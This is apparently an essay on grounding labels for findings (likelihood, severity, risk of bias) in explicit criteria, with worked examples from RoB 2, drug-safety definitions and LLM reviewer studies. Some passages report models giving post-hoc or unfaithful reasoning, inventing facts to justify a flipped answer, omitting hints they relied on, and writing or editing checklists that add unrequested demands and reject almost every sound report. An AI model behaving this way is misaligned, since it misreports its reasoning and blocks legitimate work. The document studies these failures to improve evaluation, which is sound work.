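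The IPCC currently reserves the assigning of confidence and likelihood ratings for people. A background paper for a workshop on its methods (IPCC, 2026) lists this among the things that AI "cannot" do, partly because general-purpose models tend to be overconfident. Overconfidence is a reason to test and correct a model's ratings, but it doesn't establish that no model could produce good ones. Human experts are often overconfident too, as the IPCC warns in its guidance.

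### A label from set questions

Another approach is to break the judgment into smaller questions. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, does this with RoB 2, a tool for judging whether flaws in a trial could have biased its result. Sterne, Savović and colleagues published it in 2019. Reviewers assess five "domains": how the trial assigned patients to treatments, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they selected which result to report. Reviewers then label each domain "low" risk of bias, "some concerns" or "high" risk.

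The first domain has three questions. Was the order in which patients were assigned to treatments random? Was it hidden from the people enrolling patients until each patient had joined? And do differences between the groups at the start suggest that something went wrong? Reviewers answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". The second question matters because a doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo might hold back someone very ill. If the order was random, the rule works like this, with "probably" answers treated like definite ones:

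| Was the order hidden? | Do the starting differences suggest a problem? | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Low |
| Yes | Yes | Some concerns |
| No information | No | Some concerns |
| No information | Yes | High |
| No | Either answer | High |

If the report of the drug trial says that a computer generated a random order and that the two groups were similar at the start, but not whether anyone could see the order, the level is "some concerns". If the researchers then explain by email that a separate office held the list, the level falls to "low", although nothing about the trial has changed. "Some concerns" can therefore mean that the researchers did something questionable or merely that they left out a sentence, and readers need the answers to the questions to tell which.

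The rule removes any doubt about which label follows from a set of answers. It leaves plenty of doubt about the answers. Take the question about starting differences. If a trial reports 20 independent characteristics of its patients, and each has a 5% chance of looking unusually different between the groups by luck, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so most properly randomised trials of this kind would have a suspicious-looking difference somewhere. The tool tells reviewers to disregard differences that chance could explain, but they have to judge which ones those are.

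Measured agreement between reviewers has been poor. When four reviewers independently applied RoB 2 to the same trials (Minozzi et al., 2020), the kappa for the overall level was 0.16, not much better than chance. The way the tool combines its five domains may contribute. An overall "low" requires "low" in all five, and a single "high" makes the whole result "high". If two reviewers had an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each domain, they would agree on all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and one disagreement can change the overall level. The rule also leaves room for judgment, because a reviewer can choose "high" when several domains have "some concerns" if they think that together these substantially reduce confidence in the result.

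Such a tool moves the judgment into the inputs, as CVSS does for software flaws, but it makes disagreements easier to locate. Two reviewers who disagree about "high" may find that they differ only on whether the allocation order was hidden, and can then look for the relevant sentence in the trial report. Minozzi and colleagues (2022) also found that agreement improved when reviewers had written instructions for applying the questions to their particular topic, so part of the disagreement came from vague criteria, which people can fix.

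Reviewers can also choose their answers to get the label they want. Someone who distrusts the drug trial can change its level from "some concerns" to "high" by answering "probably no" instead of "no information" when asked whether the order was hidden. Requiring a quotation or a reason for each answer helps guard against this, because a reader could then see that the trial report has no information on this and that "probably no" was a guess. RoB 2 also lets reviewers override the rule's proposed level if they justify the change. An open override is better than a false answer because readers can see it and disagree.

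### Separate scales for "severe" and "serious"

In drug safety, "severe" describes the intensity of an event and "serious" depends mainly on its outcome, though the two words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English. The International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common rules for testing medicines, defined both terms in its 1994 guideline E2A. An event is serious if it causes death, threatens the patient's life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or results in a birth defect.

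A mild heart attack is serious because the patient goes to hospital, while a severe headache that keeps a patient in bed for an afternoon and then passes is not. Seriousness, not severity, determines what a company must report urgently during a trial. If the company suspects that its drug caused an unexpected serious event, it has 15 days to tell the regulator, or 7 days for an initial report if the event was fatal or life-threatening.

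The guideline also distinguishes actual danger from hypothetical danger. An event is "life-threatening" only if the patient was at risk of dying at the time, not if it could have killed someone had it been worse. Language models had trouble with a similar distinction when they rated software flaws by what an attacker might do next rather than by what the report had demonstrated.

Outcomes are easier to verify than intensity. Two doctors may disagree about whether a headache was severe, but hospital records show whether the patient was admitted. However, a label based on outcomes also depends on things other than the patient's condition. A hospital with spare beds may admit a patient whom a crowded one would send home, so the same reaction could meet the admission criterion for "serious" at only one of them. A doctor who wants to avoid the paperwork might also keep a borderline case from meeting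 that criterion by treating the patient in the emergency department without a formal admission.

To avoid missing such cases, the guideline tells doctors to use medical judgment and count other important events as serious, such as a seizure that didn't lead to a hospital admission. This makes the definition more sensible, but doctors apply it less consistently because they can disagree about which events are important.

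Severity and seriousness also overlap in practice. The US National Cancer Institute grades the severity of side effects from 1 to 5, where grade 3, "severe", includes events for which a hospital stay is indicated, and grade 5 is death. A cancer specialist who knows the grades well could easily treat "grade 3" and "serious" as the same thing. But an event can be grade 3 without being serious, for instance if a patient who should have gone to hospital refused and recovered at home.

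Medical journals have a similar arrangement in COPE's separate notices for known problems and open questions. Definitions like these mainly help people who know them. A patient who reads that a drug caused "no serious adverse events" may conclude that nobody felt very ill, even though a third of the participants could have had severe nausea at home. If readers treat these words as they treat "likely", a glossary won't correct the misunderstanding, and the writer would do better to explain the term where it appears: "no serious adverse events (none led to death, hospital admission or lasting disability), but 30 of 90 patients had severe nausea".

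## How can a model's labels be tied to criteria and tested?

Language models can use written criteria much as human reviewers do, by answering set questions and letting a rule turn the answers into a label. If a short program applies the rule, the label always follows from the answers. The program can't check whether the answers are true, so someone also has to test the model.

### A procedure in five steps

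A reviewing model could produce each entry in a report like this:

1. Record the observation and exactly where it comes from.
2. Answer each criterion "yes", "no" or "unknown", and quote the evidence for the answer.
3. Pass the answers to a program outside the model, which computes the label by a fixed rule.
4. Label likelihood, severity and strength of evidence separately.
5. Print a range of probabilities beside every probability word.

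Researchers have tested itemised questions and computed labels on models, and printed ranges on human readers. The other steps are mostly proposals. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a grading system that fixes in advance what evidence each checklist item needs, such as a quoted sentence. The closest thing to a test of separate labels is the form that distinguished demonstrated harm from possible harm in four security reports. Nobody seems to have tested all five steps together.

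### The complete entry for 412 and 421

Before a model reviews the drug trial, someone has to write the questions and the rule. The following invented rule includes the criterion that a report should account for every patient who entered the trial.

| Do both numbers count the same patients at the same stage? | Does the report explain the difference? | Fault label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either answer | Error |
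| Unknown | No | Unexplained discrepancy |
| No | No | Incomplete reporting |
| No | Yes | None |

The label in the top row is "error" whatever the explanation, because two different counts of the same patients can't both be right. "Misreporting" is not in the table because neither question is about anyone's conduct.

To rate severity, the reviewer asks whether nine patients could reverse the trial's main result. Suppose 90 of 206 patients improved on the drug and 60 of 206 on the placebo. In the worst case for the drug, the nine would all be additional placebo patients who improved, making the placebo result 69 of 215, or 32%. The drug's 44% would still be clearly better, so the severity is low. This rating covers a wrong or incomplete count, but invented patients would need a separate entry.

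The strength of the evidence is low if the reviewer has only the published report, moderate if the authors have explained the difference, and high if someone has checked the trial's records. Suppose the reviewer initially puts the likelihood that one of the counts is wrong at 50%.

The authors then reply that 421 patients entered the trial and nine withdrew. Authors would probably write this if it were true, but they might also write it if they were mistaken or covering something up. If the probability of such a reply is 0.9 when the counts are right and 0.1 when one is wrong, the chance of a wrong count falls to

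(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10

The completed entry uses the American intelligence scale for its probability words.

| | Cause unknown | After the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and source | Results, first paragraph: 412 patients. Table of patient characteristics: 421 | Unchanged |
| Same patients at the same stage? | Unknown: neither passage gives the stage | No: the authors' email gives 421 at entry and 412 at the end |
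| Does the report explain the difference? | No: nothing in the text or footnotes | No |
| Could nine patients reverse the result? | No: 44% against 32% in the worst case | No |
| Fault label | Unexplained discrepancy | Incomplete reporting |
| Chance that a count is wrong | Roughly even chance (45–55%) | Very unlikely (5–20%) |
| Severity | Low | Low |
| Strength of evidence | Low | Moderate |

The fault label changes because one answer changed from "unknown" to "no". The reply doesn't clear the authors completely, because the published report still leaves out the withdrawals. The severity label stays the same because it doesn't depend on the cause. If a single label such as "some concerns" had been used both before and after the reply, a reader would have missed that the numbers are probably right and that the remaining problem is a missing sentence.

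### Set questions against a direct rating

The best evidence on computed labels comes from a study that used RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for rating a trial's risk of bias. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, collected 626 expert assessments and had models answer the tool's 22 questions for each. They then labelled each of the five domains in two ways, by applying Cochrane's rule to the model's answers and by asking the model for the label directly. The table shows how often each method's labels matched the experts' labels.

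| Model | Label computed from answers | Label given directly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.8% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.6% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 58.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT 5.1 | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.5% | 51.1% |

Computing the label with a rule helped three of the open models a lot and the better commercial ones a little. The paper overstates the gain when it says the rule improves accuracy "by 2-24% across models", because GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek gained practically nothing. GPT 5.1 was about equally accurate overall with computed and direct labels, but there were large differences within that result. For departures from the planned treatment, its computed labels were right 45.7% of the time and its direct labels 65.0%, so a rule can make a model's labels worse.

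Another analysis in the paper seems to contradict this accuracy table. It counts 974 cases in which GPT 5.1's direct label was right and the computed one wrong, and 245 in which the reverse was true. That makes 1,219 disagreements, but the paper also reports that the two labels differed in only about 21% of 3,129 cases, or roughly 670. The table and the other analysis can't be using the same definition of a correct label. The table fits the reported rate of disagreement, so it is probably more reliable, but the comparison needs repeating.

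Huang and colleagues also describe a "catastrophic" effect in which small inconsistencies add up. Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct label matched the one its answers implied in 87.6% of domains, but all five domains matched in only 46.8% of assessments. If matches were independent across domains, all five would match in about 52% of assessments (0.876⁵), so independent mismatches would account for most of the drop.

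None of the models agreed with the experts much more than 70% of the time, but experts often disagree with each other too. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers assessed 46 trials, and their judgments differed significantly from Cochrane's. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* cites earlier estimates of agreement between people ranging from 16% to 81%. Models seem to do better when the criteria are explicit. According to *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, they exceeded 85% accuracy on a simpler tool that relies on finding statements in the text, but their accuracy on RoB 2 domains has been as low as 57%.

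The "unknown" option can also cause problems. *ROBoto2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a model answers the RoB 2 questions, software applies the rule and an expert can edit everything. Experts used it on 276 trials of treatments for children, with GPT-3.5 supplying the answers. They replaced 42% of the model's answers, and their edits reduced the number of trials rated as high risk from 101 to 47.

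Chintalapati and colleagues found that stronger models were underconfident and tended to choose "no information" too often, even when the trial report contained the evidence. RoB 2 often treats missing information as a reason for concern, so cautious answers can add up to an alarming label. A rule therefore has to specify which label "unknown" leads to. In the rule for patient counts, it leads to "unexplained discrepancy" and never to "error".

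### Checklists against overall scores

People who use models to grade essays or chatbots face a similar choice between one overall score and a list of yes-or-no questions. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had three models grade the replies of 16 chatbots to 1,000 conversations from Brazilian users. With overall scores out of ten, the two graders that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 chatbots the same rank. With yes-or-no questions, they agreed on 14 ranks, and on all 16 after the researchers removed about a third of the questions. The removed questions included those that every chatbot passed and those whose answer changed when a grader repeated the task.

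The improvement is modest. The rankings from overall scores already had an average correlation of 0.986, so most disagreements were between chatbots ranked next to each other. The researchers also used the same graders and chatbots to choose which questions to remove, so the agreement might be less than perfect with new graders or chatbots.

In two other studies, model graders agreed more closely when they had criteria to score against. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a fixed checklist for each biomedical question raised the correlation between model graders from 0.35 to 0.82. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that cheap and expensive models gave the same exam answers nearly the same scores if they had a marking scheme. Without one, scores were higher and differed more between models.

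Models that grade alike may still disagree with people. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) compared models with human markers on 103 criteria for students' written answers. For 91 of these, replacing one human with the best model did not lower the group's agreement. The paper still recommends checking a model against people for each task and criterion, because the best set-up varies.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that models' agreement with people was about 20 points higher when the choice was pass or fail than when it included partial credit. Some of that gain comes from having fewer options, since guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common answers and 0.33 with three. The result is a reason for caution about partial credit, but not about "unknown", which records missing evidence rather than a middling result.

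If graders mostly follow the checklist, whoever writes the checklist sets the standard. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with reports on the security of invented computer systems, 24 correct and 48 with a planted flaw. A list of six checks written by a person passed 96% of the correct reports, while a list of twelve written by a model passed 4%. Both lists caught every flawed report. Changing the grading model shifted the results by only a few points.

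The model's checks demanded things the task had never asked for, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access, though they were not worded more harshly. But when Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a verdict without any checklist, it passed every report that had missed one of the planted security problems, because it had no instruction to check for completeness.

A single accuracy figure can hide an unreasonable checklist. One list that a model wrote passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. In a test set where 90% of the reports are flawed, its accuracy would be

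0.9 × 98.6% + 0.1 × 5.6% ≈ 89%

although it rejects nearly everything. Anyone who tests a reviewer's "error" labels should therefore include plenty of sound material and report the two rates separately.

### Matching hedges to internal confidence

A checklist doesn't tell a model how probable something is. For that, researchers have tried to make hedges fit the model's internal confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, scored the fit for each response. Every claim in the response gets a number for how decisively the model states it and another for the model's internal confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. The score is

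1 − (average difference between decisiveness and internal confidence)

Suppose a model writes that two patient counts differ and probably refer to the same patients. The first claim has no hedge, so it reads as a confidence of 1.0, which matches the model's internal confidence. In the second claim, "probably" reads as a confidence of 0.7, but the model's internal confidence is 0.5. The score is 1 minus the average gap between expressed and internal confidence, or 1 − (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.9.

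*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current leading models get 0.5 to 0.7 on a version of this score that weights all confidence levels equally. The weakest of these models do no better than one that states everything as fact. Such a model would always have a decisiveness of 1, so its score would equal its average confidence, which is 0.5 under this weighting.

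The MetaFaith method uses one model to write instructions that tell another to reflect on how sure it is and to express this in its answer. Without extra training, these instructions improved the match between the model's confidence and its wording by up to 61%. People preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over answers to a simple request to express uncertainty. However, the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and another model rated how decisive each claim was, with ratings that correlated with people's at about 0.67.

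Few earlier researchers aimed to make a model's words match its internal confidence. Band and colleagues (2024) and others, for example, used prompts or training to get models to state their confidence in words, but did not check for this match. Liu, Yona and colleagues found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make the words match internal confidence less well. The two aims conflict when a model confidently repeats a mistake. A hedge would warn the reader, but it would misrepresent the model's internal confidence.

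*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites the hedges after the model has answered. It beat methods that rely on prompts, but its best estimate of confidence requires the model to answer the same question many times, which takes a lot of compute. Even a hedge that matches the model's confidence on one task may not match it on another, since Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a word such as "likely" varies with the kind of question.

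Printing a numerical range beside a word such as "likely" makes the word less ambiguous, but someone still has to check the model's estimates against outcomes. Ulmer and colleagues warn that people who are uncomfortable with numbers may misread them.

### Does the label come first?

The main objection to the procedure is that a model may settle on a label first and then answer the questions to fit it. Human reviewers do this too. One security expert entered a false attack vector because the true one gave too high a score. Computing the label with a program doesn't prevent this.

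Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether models use their own checklists. In one task, a model answered several questions about a factual claim and then gave a verdict that was supposed to follow from its answers. The researchers then changed some answers so that the verdict should change too, and asked for it again. On average across 12 models, the original verdict matched the original answers in about 72% of cases, but the verdicts matched the answers both before and after the edit in only 49%.

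Larger models were sometimes worse. In a task that involved tracing a short computer program step by step and predicting its output, the largest Qwen model's prediction followed from its own trace 74% of the time, but it did so both before and after an edit only 16% of the time. The model could probably work out the answer from the program itself and so had little need for the trace.

Many of the edits were false, and a good reviewer should ignore a false entry in a checklist. But the models generally followed false edits more often than corrections, which suggests that good judgment doesn't explain why they ignored edits. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the researchers could only correct cases the model had got wrong, which may be harder.

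When the models only had to pass the answers to a program that computed the result, most of the problem disappeared, and the gap between the two rates was below 3 percentage points for most of the models tested. Firmer instructions to respect the edited answers helped in some cases and hurt in others. These results are good support for computing labels outside the model. But all the models were open ones with extended reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect may differ in the best current systems.

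Other experiments tested whether a model's answer is already settled before it starts reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measured the internal activity of five small models just before they began to reason about a yes-or-no question. On three of four tasks, a simple detector could usually predict the final answer, with scores from 0.81 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. Scores were lower, from 0.69 to 0.88, on logic puzzles, where writing out the reasoning generally helped most.

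Cox and colleagues then pushed the internal activity towards the wrong answer. The models often changed their answers and sometimes invented facts to support the new ones. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar when reasoning models decided whether to use a software tool. The researchers could sometimes detect the decision before the first word of reasoning, and when they flipped it, the reasoning often justified the new choice.

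Models also leave out reasons that affected their answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that had used hints mentioned them in only 1 to 20% of cases.

There is also evidence that a model's stated reasons affect its answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small models puzzles that required looking up two to six invented facts in a row. They replaced the model's internal representation of one stated step with the representation from a puzzle where that step had a different result. In the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the final answer changed to the predicted one 77% of the time, compared with 11% when they made the replacement at a random place. When they edited the written text instead, the answer changed as predicted 88% of the time, so experiments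 that only edit text may overestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

The smaller Qwen3 model relied on its stated steps less, and the rate at which it did so fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step ones. But taken together, the experiments suggest that models use their stated reasons most when they can't reach the answer without them. That favours narrow questions whose answers a model has to look up. To answer "Do both numbers count the same patients?", the model has to check the text and the footnotes, while it can answer "Is this a serious problem?" from a general impression. It would also make sense to hide the rule and the possible labels until the model has answered, although this is untested.

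A model that chooses a label before answering the criteria questions can still produce a sound entry. If the answers are true and the quotations are accurate, a reader can derive the label from them, however the model reached it. But the entry may leave out evidence the model never looked for. A model that has settled on "error" might quote two conflicting counts correctly and miss the footnote that explains the difference. When a model answers "no" to a question such as whether the source explains the difference, it should therefore list the places it searched.

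### Four ways to test a label

The easiest test is to repeat the run. This detects labels that depend on chance, and comparing the individual answers shows which question is responsible. Five runs are often too few. If a model gives a different label 10% of the time, all five will agree in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵), and the instability will go unnoticed. Repetition also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

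A tester can also swap details that shouldn't matter, such as the drug's name or the country where the trial took place. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, it made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

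Each version gets 30 attempts because a single changed answer could be chance. Predicting the result is a poor substitute for running the test. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none helped it predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. Swapping can detect only the influences that someone thinks to test, and people may disagree about what is irrelevant. For instance, an author's earlier retractions might be a legitimate reason to look harder at a trial.

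One way to test whether tone affects a model's label is to reword a report while keeping its facts the same. One version of a trial report might describe "a rigorous study with excellent follow-up" and another might give the same numbers without the praise. If the label changes, the model was responding to the praise. Rewording can easily change how certain a claim sounds, so a person should first confirm that every question in the criteria still has the same answer. A model can also pass this test with a wrong label if it overlooks a decisive footnote in both versions.

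In the last test, a second reader gets the recorded answers and the rule, but not the original label or the trial report. For the first version of the 412/421 entry, the reader should choose "unexplained discrepancy". If the reader chooses a different label, either the rule is ambiguous or the reviewer relied on something it didn't record. When a program computes the label, this test is useful mainly for entries where someone has overridden the program and for judgments without a formula, such as the starting estimate of an even chance.

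A second reader who works only from the model's answers will reach the same label even if those answers are false. If the model had no evidence for its "yes" to the question about the same patients, both readers would still get "error". Someone has to check at least a sample of the answers against the trial report.

### Cost, rigidity and cases that no criterion fits

A model can answer many small questions cheaply. Malaquias Junior and colleagues put the cost of grading a new chatbot at about $2.10 for 8,408 yes-or-no questions. A trained person needs more than half an hour to apply the RoB 2 risk-of-bias tool to one trial, according to Chintalapati and colleagues.

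Testing labels costs more than tying them to criteria. Investigating one behaviour with the method of Karvonen and colleagues costs $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with cheaper models. Estimating internal confidence from 20 extra answers per finding would take 4,000 answers for a report with 200 findings. It may be sensible to reserve the expensive tests for labels that could lead to a retraction or a change of treatment, and to test only a random sample of the others.

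The cost depends partly on whether a model answers the questions together or one at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly used separate questions to avoid a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. It is unclear how much this effect matters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to measure it in essay marking, but the estimates for the same human markers ranged from 0.00–0.26 under one statistical method to 0.36–0.59 under another.

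Checklists can also reject too many sound reports. Suppose a report has to pass ten checks, and each wrongly fails 5% of sound reports. If the mistakes are independent, only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of sound reports will pass. Asgari and colleagues compared ways of grading answers based on source documents. Graders who judged freely accepted 81% of the answers that people had judged faithful to the sources, but graders with ten strict checks accepted only 41%. Some checks ruled out any inference beyond the source, while people had accepted small ones.

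For one list of security checks, allowing a report to fail one check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. A looser rule may also let more flawed reports through, so it is better to find out which checks wrongly reject correct reports. Asgari and colleagues divide the responsibility for each rejected report equally among the checks that rejected it. A check that rejects two correct reports alone, and a third together with two other checks, gets a blame of 1 + 1 + 1/3 ≈ 2.3. Its credit is the same sum over flawed reports. A check with high blame and low credit needs rewriting.

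Letting a model rewrite a checklist is risky. When Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed a good checklist written by a person, it added demands such as advice on repairs, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another checklist, it deleted an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, calling it "vague". The share of omissions the checklist caught that nobody had anticipated then fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

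An open question of that kind is the best way to catch problems that no criterion fits. Suppose the drug trial's patient counts match, but two columns of blood-pressure readings from different months are identical. The questions about counts don't cover this, and labelling it an "unexplained discrepancy" would make it look like a typing mistake. The model should record the two columns and their source, write "no criterion applies" in place of a fault label, and pass the entry to a person. If such cases keep turning up, people can add a criterion for them. They should then apply it to the old entries too, so that each label means the same thing throughout.
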